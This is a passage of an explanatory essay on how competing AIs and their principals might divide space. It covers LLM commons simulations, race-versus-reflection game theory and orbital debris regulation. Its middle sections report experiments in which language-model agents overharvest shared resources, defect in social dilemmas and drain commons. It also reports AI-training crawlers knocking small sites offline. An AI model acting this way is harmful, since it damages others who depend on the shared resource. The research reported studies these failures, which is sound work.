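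The reply is reasonable, and the baseline predicts shares well in a race between equally rich and equally determined principals. But it doesn't predict how much will be left to share. The button game is a bigger problem for the baseline, because in that game the shares themselves depend on who is willing to risk ruin. Nobody has estimated how large that effect would be among billions of people.

### Five agents and a lake

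Some evidence about how AIs share resources comes from simulations, many of which involve fishing. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called GovSim, in which five copies of the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the copies privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the lake starts full, each copy can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. Other versions involve a pasture and a polluted river.

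Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models and counted how often the resource lasted twelve months. It did in 53% of runs with GPT-4o, the best model, 47% with Claude 3 Opus and 40% with GPT-4-turbo. Most of the other models never sustained it that long, and the smaller ones usually exhausted it in the first month.

These failures mostly differ from the tragedy Hardin described, in which herders calculate correctly and are still ruined. Five agents who empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each, when they could have had about 120 tons each over the year, so the models did badly even by selfish standards. When asked to choose a catch on their own, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. *Reproducibility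 Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also suggests that the agents may have been unable to predict the long-term effects of their actions.

Talking helped, as it did in Ostrom's experiments with people. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more. But cooperation was fragile even when agents could talk. When a newcomer seeking only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch over the year fell by almost half. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

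*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which studies agents with unequal power, points out that every agent in GovSim had the same role and the same right to fish. The agents also had the same instructions, so the basic game did not represent users who wanted different things. *Social Priors* (2026) found that replacing one of the five agents with a more cooperative or more antisocial one changed how well the whole group did.

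### Agents with different users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a world of personal AIs, with 512 simulated users. Each user picks one of three language models and tells it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The model writes a strategy in plain words and then turns it into a program. The programs play in anonymous groups and can't communicate. Users then compare results, and those who did badly tend to copy the choices of those who did well.

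In one game, players share a resource, such as a forest, that regrows between rounds. In another, they can contribute to a public good that benefits everyone. In the third, they can prevent a disaster only if enough of them contribute. The table shows how well the groups did after 2,000 generations of copying, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
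|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |

In the shared-resource game, 56% of users still told their AIs to act for the group when the groups were small, but only 19% did when they were large. This is partly because a selfish player in a large group hardly notices the damage. Under the game's rules, one player who takes a double harvest leaves the next round's stock 16% smaller in a group of four, but less than 1% smaller in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues think group selection also contributes. Some small groups happen to consist entirely of cooperative players, who do very well, so others copy them.

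*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same danger for companies, whose agents might together drain a reservoir or overload a power line while each does its job. Agents that respect the shared resource soon lose out to those that don't. This has already happened with web crawlers, which download pages to train AI. Willis and colleagues recount that crawlers competing for data sent so much traffic to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went down.

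Wealth may matter as well as selfishness. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) considers what happens if the agents of well-resourced users keep getting all the scarce appointments or winning all the bids. It suggests that the company running the platform could cap what each user gets or set up a priority queue. No company is in a position to impose such limits on the use of resources in space.

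Willis and colleagues treat their results as a sign of possible risks, not a forecast. They used small, inexpensive models, and each player could only cooperate or defect. Above all, the agents had no way to make a deal, so the experiment shows only how they behave without one.

### Contracts and mediators

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did let agents make deals. They told six language models to earn as many points as possible for themselves in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. With no way to make a deal, the models got 7% of the gain that full cooperation would have brought. The newer models almost always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

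The researchers then changed the rules in several ways. With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each did. In one game, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends up with only 1 point and has no reason to defect. With mediators, players could let a third party with a published plan decide for them. For example, the mediator might cooperate if both players used it and defect if only one did.

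| Rules | Share of the cooperative gain |
|---|---|
| No way to make a deal | 7% |
| Reputation, with full histories | 23% |
| Reputation, with short histories | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediators | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

When the researchers simulated users switching to the models that earned the most, repeated play, mediators and contracts all came close to 100%. In Willis and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, copying successful users spread selfishness through the large groups. Competition between AI users can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on which behaviour the rules reward.

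Tewolde and colleagues also proved that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players, if repeated play and reputation last long enough and reputation includes full histories. But it is also stable for everyone to defect and refuse every contract, which is the possibility that worried Bryan. Contracts also work only if one side can offer the other something it values. A person who believes a galaxy belongs to their god may not trade it for anything.

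### Laws that agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added a legislature to GovSim, and the agents had to make their own rules. They could propose laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them, and the simulation enforced any law that passed. Laws could limit catches, fine cheats, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish per round to survive.

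When there was enough fish for everyone, the community lasted twelve rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. Each figure comes from only 40 runs, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made. When the lake could no longer feed all five, laws made almost no difference, and only one run in 40 succeeded. Agents often proposed expelling somebody so that the rest could live, but they nearly always voted such laws down.

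Support for a law depended heavily on how it presented the loss. Rehm varied when one law would expel somebody. When the expulsion was immediate, so that the preview named the victim, 8% of votes were in favour. When it would happen only in a future crisis, so that the preview named nobody, 55% were in favour. A gap remained even when voters saw the full program. This suggests that a division of space may be easier to agree on before anyone knows who would win the race, though the agents may simply have paid less attention to a harm that the preview didn't show.

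The agents also did better when they started with a full treasury. They shared it out and hardly ever proposed expelling anyone, and their success rate rose to 27.5%, even though the lake was still too small. Negotiators dividing up space would have much more to share than a lake of fish, so they could perhaps win over holdouts by giving them more, without making anyone much poorer. But this would only work on holdouts who want more resources, not on someone whose goal is to deny resources to others.

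### What fishing games can show about abler AIs

The models in these experiments are much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, let alone an AI that could plan a voyage to another galaxy. Some of their failures should disappear as models improve, since a more capable AI would see that emptying a lake in the first month is foolish. But in the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, taking more does benefit the individual, and a better strategist would only see this sooner. The newer models in the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues defected readily, which fits that expectation, although the evidence comes from only six models.

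Cooperation is also easier over a lake than over a galaxy. Fish grow back, so even a selfish agent has reason to leave some, and the agents see each other's catches every month and can respond. A galaxy goes to whoever arrives first, and a rival may learn of a broken promise only after it has lost. Repeated play and reputation can therefore do little in a race for galaxies, which leaves contracts and mediators. But in the experiments, the software transferred the points automatically, and no agent could block a transfer or overpower the mediator.

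None of these experiments used agents serving people who disagreed about what the resource was for. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. One agent might serve someone who wants to fish the lake, another someone who wants it left untouched, and a third someone who wants to keep it from the other two. The agents could negotiate before the season opened. If they could also break their contracts and accept a penalty, researchers could see which deals survived without an enforcer.

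## Whether anyone can afford to reflect before expanding

Several of the schemes for dividing space assume that people will have time to reflect first. Plan A's supplement considers handing out galaxies in stages over a thousand years, and Forethought wants careful reflection before anyone fixes a universal code. People need time to work out what they want on reflection, and they might not have it in a race. How much someone loses by waiting depends mostly on whether everyone else is waiting too.

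### What a year of waiting loses

A civilisation with no rivals still loses reachable space if it delays, because the universe is expanding. A light signal sent a year later ends up one light year short of where it would otherwise have reached, measured by the galaxies' present distances. The limit of reach, 16.5 billion light years away, therefore moves in by one light year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the fraction of reachable volume lost is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion and also estimates the loss from longer delays.

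| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 in our own Local Group |

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste" even though whole galaxies are lost every year, because the fraction of galaxies lost matters more than the number. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a successful launch, or what people go on to do in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion.

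Stars also keep shining into empty space while people reflect. A star like the Sun gives off about one ten-billionth of its lifetime output each year, which increases the loss from waiting by about half for someone who planned to live on starlight.

Danger at home could matter far more. If each year brought a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that people could have survived by settling other stars, that risk would outweigh the lost galaxies 5,000 times over. It is a better reason to leave early than the receding galaxies, although a few nearby settlements would be enough to address it, and Stone thinks that settlements bring their own dangers.

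### A rival that doubles every month

In a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman imagined a state releasing machines that copy themselves across the Moon and the asteroids. If the machines double twelve times in a year, there will be 4,096 times as many when a rival starts a year later. The rival may soon have equally good technology, but the first state's lead could be permanent because no unclaimed material would be left.

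Shulman derives monthly doubling from how quickly equipment can make up for the resources used to build it. In a sunny desert, the best solar panels take about eight months to generate the energy used to make them. Panels cost around $1,800 a watt in the 1950s and about $1 now, so another tenfold improvement doesn't seem far-fetched to him, and it would cut the eight months to less than one. Building the factories takes extra energy, which Shulman thinks better designs could offset.

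*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2013), an engineering study of robotic industry on the Moon, describes slower growth. In its fastest case, 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes, which is about ten doublings. The industry then takes a few more decades to reach millions of times the capacity of the United States. Each doubling probably takes closer to a year than a month.

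The difference matters because, if both sides double in size every D years, a lead of L years makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as large as the follower. The table shows the advantage a one-year lead gives if both sides begin with the same equipment, grow at the same rate and keep whatever they reach first.

| Doubling time | Leader's size compared with the follower's | Follower's share once nothing is unclaimed |
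|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 0.02% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 6% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 20% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 33% |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 41% |

People who start late do get something, then, but at Shulman's rate it is very little.

### Two players who would both rather wait

Suppose A and B can each start expanding now or reflect for a year first. There are 100 galaxies to claim, and machines double every month. Each player cares only about their own galaxies, valuing each one at 1 if their reflected goals determine what happens there and 0.4 if rushed goals do. A's result comes first in each cell.

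| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 0.02, 40 |
| A rushes | 40, 0.02 | 20, 20 |

A does better by waiting if B waits too, but if B rushes, waiting leaves A with almost nothing, so A rushes as well. Each then gets 20 instead of the 50 they would get if both waited. A should wait only if it thinks the chance of B rushing is below about one in three. Two players who both want to reflect can end up racing because neither is sure the other will wait.

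Slower growth removes this fear. With a doubling time of six months, a player who waits while the other rushes still gets 20 galaxies and uses them well. That is no worse than rushing too, so neither player loses anything by waiting.

The incentive to rush grows with the number of players. If three players all wait, each gets 33. But with monthly doubling, one who rushes while the others wait takes nearly everything, which is worth 40 even with rushed goals. So a player does better by rushing even if certain that the others will wait. Among billions of players, a lone rusher would get about 4,096 times an equal share. Waiting could compete with that only if reflection made each galaxy thousands of times more valuable. Some people might think it does, because if only a very narrow range of futures is any good, a single probe with the right goals could be worth more than a trillion with the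 wrong ones.

These figures assume that nobody reacts for a year. If the others instead notice and start a month later, the rusher ends up at most twice as large as each of them, and twice as many galaxies at 0.4 each are worth less than an equal share at 1 each. This holds for any number of players if the others respond within about 40 days. Principals who want time to think may therefore benefit more from quick detection than from a promise.

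### Engineering might finish before philosophy

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI risk researcher, argued in an online post that most work on the welfare of digital minds could wait, because there would be plenty of time to think before anyone set the goals of interstellar probes. The people in charge would get those goals badly wrong only if they were in a great hurry, or if they consulted superintelligent advisers at length and still chose badly, and Stein-Perlman thought both unlikely.

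Another participant thought a rush quite likely. Forecasters put the chance that several powers will share control of advanced AI at about half, and in that case rushing may be the default. The participant guessed that engineers would work out how to build a probe that travels as fast as physics allows before anyone settled the philosophical question of what to do with the cosmos. Anyone in a race has to launch as soon as the engineering is done, with goals they might well have rejected after more thought. They will also have put most of their computing power into winning, which leaves little for thinking.

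Stein-Perlman pointed out that a slightly faster probe can leave later and still arrive first. But like Sandberg's analysis of launch dates, this only justifies waiting for better engines, which may be ready long before people have settled their values.

AI might speed up the philosophy as well. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that AI would probably add more solid knowledge in the physical sciences, but might make a more dramatic difference to questions of judgement, where people now reason badly. He suggested training AIs to be accurate on questions with checkable answers, then using those answers to constrain their reasoning about questions that nobody can check directly. If people of every party and religion trained AIs this way and got the same results, the agreement itself would be persuasive, as it is when scientists of different faiths agree on roughly when the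 dinosaurs lived.

Dai has warned for years that AI could be unusually bad at philosophy. Training needs either huge amounts of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. People also don't understand how philosophical progress works, so they may not know what to train for. Shulman's method addresses part of this problem, since many disputes about values rest on checkable factual claims. It helps less with questions such as whether a galaxy of identical happy minds is better than a varied one.

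Even if Shulman is right, AI would speed up the engineering as well as the philosophy, so what a player loses by waiting depends on how much later the philosophy is finished. If machines double every month and the philosophy is ready a month after the probes, a player who waits for it will be half the size of a rival who didn't. If the philosophy is ready a year after the probes, the player will again be about a four-thousandth of the rival's size.

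Human thinking may be the slowest part of reflection. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human brains and institutions work at their usual speed. They compare this to living through the last hundred years of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also quote Robert F. Kennedy, who thought the Cuban missile crisis would have gone quite differently, and at far greater risk, if the US had had to decide within 24 hours. An AI could present every relevant argument to the person it represents in an afternoon, but that person would still have to weigh them or trust the AI's prediction of where more thought would lead.

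Some people wouldn't take time to reflect even if the race to expand ended. A third participant in the exchange worried about leaders who feel no need for advice on what the future should look like. An intent-aligned AI might carry out their hasty plan very competently without ever asking whether it was wise.

### Claiming first and deciding later

A racer could also launch probes before deciding what they should do. Shulman's probes that follow later orders would lose hardly any speed, and their owner could send the orders long after launch. According to Ord, a craft that travels at a constant 99% of the speed of light gets 99% as far as light does. Its farthest destination is then about 165 million light years short of the farthest point light can reach, so its owner could think for roughly 165 million years before a message would arrive too late to matter.

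This weakens the case that a race forces people to expand with goals they chose in a hurry. They would have to build and launch probes quickly, but could make the most important decisions later. If a probe reached a galaxy before its orders did, it could only guard the galaxy until they arrived.

Being able to claim galaxies now and reflect later also makes racing more attractive. In the game above, a player who rushes against a waiting rival gets 40 because rushed goals ruin more than half the value of its galaxies. If it can reflect after claiming them, it gets nearly 100, compared with 50 for waiting, so it rushes whatever the other player does. If both rush, each still gets 50, minus whatever they burn on the way. Probes that wait for orders would therefore protect reflection but intensify the race, and how much that would waste depends on the unsettled questions about fuel and harvesting.

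The orders also have to come from the right person. Over thousands of years, somebody could seize the transmitter and gain control of every galaxy whose probe was still waiting. A principal might prefer to fix the goals at launch for fear of this, or for fear of changing their own mind, like the believers who would ask their AIs to keep them faithful forever.

A large lead also gives a competitor time to reflect. In *How to make the future better*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that a country or coalition far ahead in AI could slow down or stop at crucial moments and still stay ahead. The same would be true in space. If both sides doubled in size every month, a leader with a year's head start could reflect for eleven months and still be twice the size of its rival. But the leader would need to know how far behind its rival was, and the rival would have a strong reason to hide this.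 Only the leader would get the extra time. MacAskill warns that plans relying on a single leader increase the risk of autocracy, in which case everyone else's reflection might have little influence.

### First movers around the Sun

If one competitor takes control of the solar system first, the race for other stars might be decided before it starts. Stone describes three stages at which somebody could gain control of the long-term future. The first is on Earth, through superintelligent AI or self-replicating machines. The second is in the solar system, through a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The third is in the galaxy. Stone expects the contest to be decided on Earth or around the Sun, and would regard its spread to other stars as a failure because it would bring conflict and waste.

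The first mover's advantage in Stone's second stage comes from compounding growth. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan, 99% of the material comes out of Mercury in the last four years. Stone adapted their model and found that the collectors cover 80 times their original area after four years. If the first mover had begun with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion to catch up, and might be unable to build and launch so much equipment at once. Competitors could also shade one another's collectors by building closer to the Sun.

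In Stone's model, growth of 80 times in four years means doubling every seven or eight months, so a one-year lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about three. That is a serious handicap for the follower, but far smaller than Shulman's factor of 4,096. Stone suspects that machines could build collectors within days or weeks, unless a shortage of some rare material slowed them.

A long lead also requires rivals who are slow to react. One commenter told Stone that a year's head start would be decisive, so no faction with the technology would let another have one. Stone replied that a weaker power might move first by investing in space while the leaders were busy on Earth, perhaps disguising the project as asteroid mining. Stone gave this only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long. Another commenter objected that hardly any of the technology exists, and that developing the rest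 quickly would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme and impossible to keep secret.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubted that the second stage adds much. He suggested that Earth has so much room for growth that a leader could gain a decisive advantage without going to space. Stone accepted that this might be right.

Today's energy use could double about ten times before it reached a tenth of the sunlight that hits Earth, and another 34 times before it reached the Sun's whole output. With monthly doubling, a leader one year ahead would use up Earth's ten doublings before its rival had begun, as Davidson expects. If the lead were only two or three months, the rival could catch up on its own territory once the leader ran out of room. In space the rival would have no such territory, because nobody owns anything there yet. Stone's second stage therefore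 matters most when several powers finish the first nearly level, as billions of competing AIs probably would.

### Agreements to wait

MacAskill proposes delaying both large-scale mining in the solar system and settlement beyond it. Countries could ban the use of certain resources, require approval from many governments or start with informal norms. New space laws could include a clause requiring international agreement for any journey beyond the solar system. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone expects to make the trip soon.

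Delaying expansion into the solar system would also limit how fast the world changes. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so leaving the rest unused would cap industrial growth at a far lower level. MacAskill expects most leaders to welcome this, since they rarely want to gamble on a new world order. Leaders might also share the benefits in return for an agreement, and MacAskill argues that getting 80% of very large resources is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of them. That is true for most people, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, and values twice as many twice as much, would find the two equally good.

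Countries could also build trust in steps. One might promise to limit how many power stations it adds each year and keep its word, and another might then do the same. MacAskill thinks cheating would be hard to hide, given how well governments spy on one another. If so, countries might react quickly enough that no one would gain by rushing, though it is easier to watch a few governments than billions of people with capable AIs.

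Some of the restrictions could take effect only when needed. If the space economy doubled every month, waiting until it reached 1% of the size of the Earth's would be too late. It would overtake the Earth's less than seven months later, and the parties would probably need longer than that to agree on how to measure it. An earlier sign, such as the first factory in space that can copy most of its own parts, would leave more time. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on the legal framework for claims in space to begin now, since institutions move slowly and some agreements may be possible only before AI progress speeds up.

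MacAskill would also have major new commitments lapse unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms wouldn't last helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

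Expiry dates suit permits to use a resource better than bans on taking it. If a ban on claiming galaxies ended on a known date, competitors would spend its last years building launchers and start launching probes as soon as it ended. Nobody could call the probes back if the parties later changed their minds. It would be safer to let permits expire but keep the ban in force until the parties agreed on a replacement. Any party that liked the ban could then delay a replacement, but by Ord's figures a century of deadlock would lose only about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies.

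## What crowding in Earth orbit shows

Low Earth orbit, the region within 2,000 kilometres of the ground, is open to any country or company that can pay for a launch. Two NASA scientists warned in 1978 that it could fill with wreckage, so governments have had decades to agree on limits. The history since then gives some idea of whether users of a shared resource in space make rules before they badly need them.

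### How collisions multiply

The number of pairs of satellites that might collide grows roughly with the square of the number of satellites. If 10,000 satellites share a band of altitudes, they form about 50 million pairs. If each pair had a one-in-50-million chance of colliding in a year, there would be one collision a year on average. With 20,000 satellites, there would be about 200 million pairs and an average of four collisions a year. Operators can steer working satellites out of the way, but not dead satellites or fragments.

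Objects in low orbit often meet at around 10 kilometres a second. At that speed, a one-gram fragment has as much energy as a one-tonne car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour. In 2009 a working American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided and left about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais had warned in 1978 that such fragments would cause further collisions and build up a belt of debris. When these collisions become self-sustaining, people call the process Kessler syndrome.

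Whether debris keeps multiplying through collisions depends on how long fragments stay in orbit. Below about 600 kilometres, the thin air usually drags them down within several years, but above 1,000 kilometres they can stay up for a thousand years or more. Suppose each fragment has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of smashing a large object, and each collision makes 1,000 new fragments. A fragment that stays up for five years then produces 0.05 others on average, and the debris dies out. One that stays up for 500 years produces five, so the amount of debris keeps growing even if nobody launches anything again. The European Space Agency (ESA) thinks debris across orbit as a whole would now keep increasing without further launches, and its 2025 report, quoted in heise's *ESA report warns of space debris and overcrowded orbit*, describes this as the scientific consensus.

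### Who pays for a collision

Suppose each of the 10,000 satellites is worth $5 million and has a different owner. One more satellite could collide with any of the others, which adds a one-in-5,000 chance of a collision each year. Suppose the collision would destroy two satellites and its fragments would later destroy two more. The expected damage is then $4,000 a year, of which the new satellite's owner bears $1,000 and other owners $3,000. If the satellite earns $2,500 a year after all other costs, its owner gains $1,500 a year by launching it, while the owners as a group lose $1,500 a year.

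A firm that already owned two-thirds of the satellites would bear $3,000 of the damage, lose $500 and decide not to launch. SpaceX is close to this position. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) cites a newspaper report that Elon Musk, who runs the company, controls two-thirds of all active satellites. SpaceX therefore has a strong interest in keeping orbit safe, and *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites* describes its plan to lower about 4,400 satellites during 2026 to reduce the risk of collisions.

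A dominant firm may still benefit if crowding keeps rivals out. When SpaceX applied to launch 15,000 satellites for mobile phone service, the satellite company Viasat complained to regulators that the expansion would make SpaceX more able and more willing to shut other operators out of limited orbits and radio frequencies.

### What is in orbit now

ESA's *Space Environment Statistics* (2025) gives these figures for May 2025. The counts of debris by size are estimates from a statistical model, because most small pieces are impossible to track.

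| Objects in orbit | Number |
|---|---|
| Working satellites | about 11,600 |
| Tracked objects of all kinds | about 41,670 |
| Objects larger than 10 cm | 54,000 |
| Debris from 1 to 10 cm | 1.2 million |
| Debris from 1 mm to 1 cm | 140 million |

About 14,240 satellites, working or dead, were then in orbit. By February 2026 the number had reached 16,910, according to ESA figures in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). On average, ten new payloads now go up each day and just over three intact satellites or rocket bodies come down, according to ESA's latest annual review (2026).

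Collisions remain rare. ESA has confirmed only four between catalogued objects since the space age began, although debris too small to track has probably caused some other damage. But avoiding collisions takes more and more work. SpaceX told its regulator that its Starlink internet satellites had made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or roughly 800 a day. SpaceX moves its satellites at a much lower level of risk than most operators do, so most of these manoeuvres avoided collisions that were unlikely anyway.

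ESA's projections are much worse than the record so far. If present behaviour continues, it expects runaway growth in the numbers of objects and collisions in low orbit over the next 100 years. Its index of the long-term harm from current activity worsened about tenfold in 2025. These figures extend present behaviour a century ahead, so they are more a warning about that behaviour than a forecast. They also leave out every project still awaiting launch, including the largest.

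### A million data centres

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, for permission to put up to a million data centres in orbit. The data centres would run AI on sunlight, which is nearly continuous in orbits that follow the line between day and night. SpaceX called the system a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power" (quoted in FCC, 2026). *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists nine companies with such plans, five of them American.

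Adding a million satellites would multiply the number in orbit by about 60 and the number of pairs that could collide by about 3,600. The risk should rise far less than that, because SpaceX would spread the satellites over six bands of altitude and steer them. But each satellite would be a large target, 70 to 75 metres long according to Szondy (2026), *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

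Viasat, Amazon's satellite business and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application. Astronomers objected that the satellites would be bright for long periods of the night. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, wanted a technical review that covered launches, re-entries and the loss of dark skies as well as radio interference. The environmental law group Earthjustice petitioned for a single review of all the orbital data centre proposals. A single review matters because a regulator who takes applications one at a time can find each acceptable and still approve too many. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) presented the system as a way to meet surging demand for AI computing.

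The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026. According to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), the agency found that the plan served the public interest and was consistent with its debris rules. It dismissed objections on matters outside its authority, such as the environment. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the United States was leading the world into "the era of super intelligence". The astrophysicist Adam Becker called the plan a fantasy, because shedding the computers' heat in a vacuum is hard and launching so much equipment is expensive.

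The approval is only partial. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the FCC accepted the debris plan only for the two altitude bands below 600 kilometres. SpaceX must file a final plan before using the other four, which start at 686 kilometres or higher. The FCC normally requires satellites in this region to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their missions. SpaceX wants the option of moving some of the higher satellites to disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, and the FCC has postponed that decision.

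The FCC had made a similar distinction in January. It let SpaceX add 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, but SatNews (2026) reports that it deferred a decision on 14,988 more meant for orbits above 600 kilometres. That caution is justified because debris lasts longest at those altitudes.

The licence also requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040. Smith explains that the FCC sets such deadlines so that companies don't hold frequencies that others could use. But a company that risks losing orbits it doesn't occupy also has a reason to launch early, much as Haddock's homesteaders moved west too soon. To meet the last deadline, SpaceX would have to launch nearly 700 satellites a day for two years, compared with ten a day worldwide now.

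### Charging for the use of orbit

If each owner ignores most of the damage a satellite may cause, the textbook remedy is to charge for that damage. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, estimated the right charge and how much it would help. They combined a physical model of satellites and debris at altitudes between 100 and 2,000 kilometres with an economic model of the firms that launch satellites. They fitted the physical model to records going back to 1957 and the economic model to the industry's revenues and costs from 2005 to 2015.

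In the version without a fee, firms keep launching as long as they expect one more satellite to pay for itself. In the version with a fee, they stop when one more satellite would cost the industry more than it earns, counting the satellites it might destroy. Each year's fee is the part of that cost an owner would otherwise ignore. It starts at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rises by around 14% a year, to $235,000 in 2040. For comparison, the average satellite made a profit of about $2.1 million in 2015.

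The fee raises the long-run value of the industry in 2040 from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion. In 95% of the runs with different plausible settings, the fee made the industry between 4.2 and 6.5 times as valuable. A modest fee can do this because open access had destroyed so much value, as in Gordon's fisheries. Starting the fee in 2025 instead of 2020 would reduce the industry's value in 2040 by about $300 billion, and starting in 2035 would reduce it by about $700 billion.

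Cleaning up debris did much less. Rao and colleagues assumed that somebody removed half of all debris every year for free, and found that this recovered at most 9.5% of the value lost to open access. In the worst case, it made the loss about 3% larger. If firms will accept a 0.1% yearly chance of losing a satellite, a cleaner orbit attracts more launches until the risk is back at 0.1%. ESA considers active removal necessary to stop the amount of debris from growing. Both can be right, since removal clears old wreckage but leaves firms with an incentive to add more, which a fee would address.

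Rao and colleagues ask readers to treat their dollar figures as correct only to the nearest order of magnitude. Their model leaves out collisions between pieces of debris, so it can't simulate Kessler syndrome and probably understates the benefit of a fee. It also assumes that satellites stay in orbit for about 30 years, far longer than the FCC's five-year rule now allows, which pushes the estimate up.

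Its data also come from before the large constellations, when orbit held fewer than 2,000 working satellites with many different owners. Later research has relaxed some of these assumptions. Akhil Rao and Giacomo Rondina (2022), in *Open access to orbit and runaway space debris growth*, allowed for Kessler syndrome and found that open access can lead to it. Julien Guyot, Rao and Sébastien Rouillon (2023) modelled a few large constellations competing and concluded that this competition also reduces the benefit people get from orbit. Neither result replaces the $3 trillion figure, but both suggest that the basic problem remains in a more realistic setting.

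At the 2040 rate, operators of a million satellites would owe $235 billion a year. That is about a third of the $686 billion that the whole space economy was worth in 2025, according to figures in Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). The right fee for a data centre might be quite different, because satellites vary in size, altitude and ability to avoid collisions. Rao and colleagues suggest charging for a standard unit of risk. ESA already uses a similar measure, an index that gives each mission a score reflecting how much its debris would endanger nearby satellites.

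If only one country charged a fee, operators might just register elsewhere. Aerospace Testing International reports that every launching country would have to take part, about a dozen with their own rockets and more than 30 that own satellites. They would all have to charge the same amount for the same risk, but each could keep the money it collected. Eight Pacific island countries and a territory of New Zealand similarly sell tuna-fishing days at a common minimum price. Their scheme grew out of an earlier fishing agreement between neighbours who all wanted more from foreign fleets. The countries that use space have less in common, and several of them are military rivals.

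### Who makes the rules now

No international body decides how many satellites can be in orbit. Governments file their operators' plans with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which gives earlier filings priority when radio signals might interfere. Each government then licenses and supervises its own operators, as the Outer Space Treaty requires. Rules for disposing of old satellites are mostly national, although space agencies have agreed on voluntary guidelines.

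American control over orbital data centres rests on a narrow basis, the licensing of their radios. The FCC approved a million satellites this way, although they would normally communicate by laser and use radio only as a backup. SpaceX told the FCC that the usual number transmitting by radio at any time would be zero. The FCC regards the satellites' effects on astronomy and the environment as outside its jurisdiction, and the American Astronomical Society points out that no other licensing agency can take the harm to optical and infrared astronomy into account.

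Of Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons, monitoring is the one orbit meets best. The European Union's tracking service started with five countries in 2016 and now has 19, with around 70 sensors. The Brussels Times' *EU space-tracking scheme marks 10 years as orbital collision risks rise* (2026) reports that the service helps protect more than 700 satellites and that over 400 organisations, some outside the EU, use its data. SpaceX will also have to report twice a year on how many data centres are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often it acted to avoid a close approach. Monitoring is weakest for debris between 1 and 10 centimetres, most of which is too small to track but large enough to wreck a satellite.

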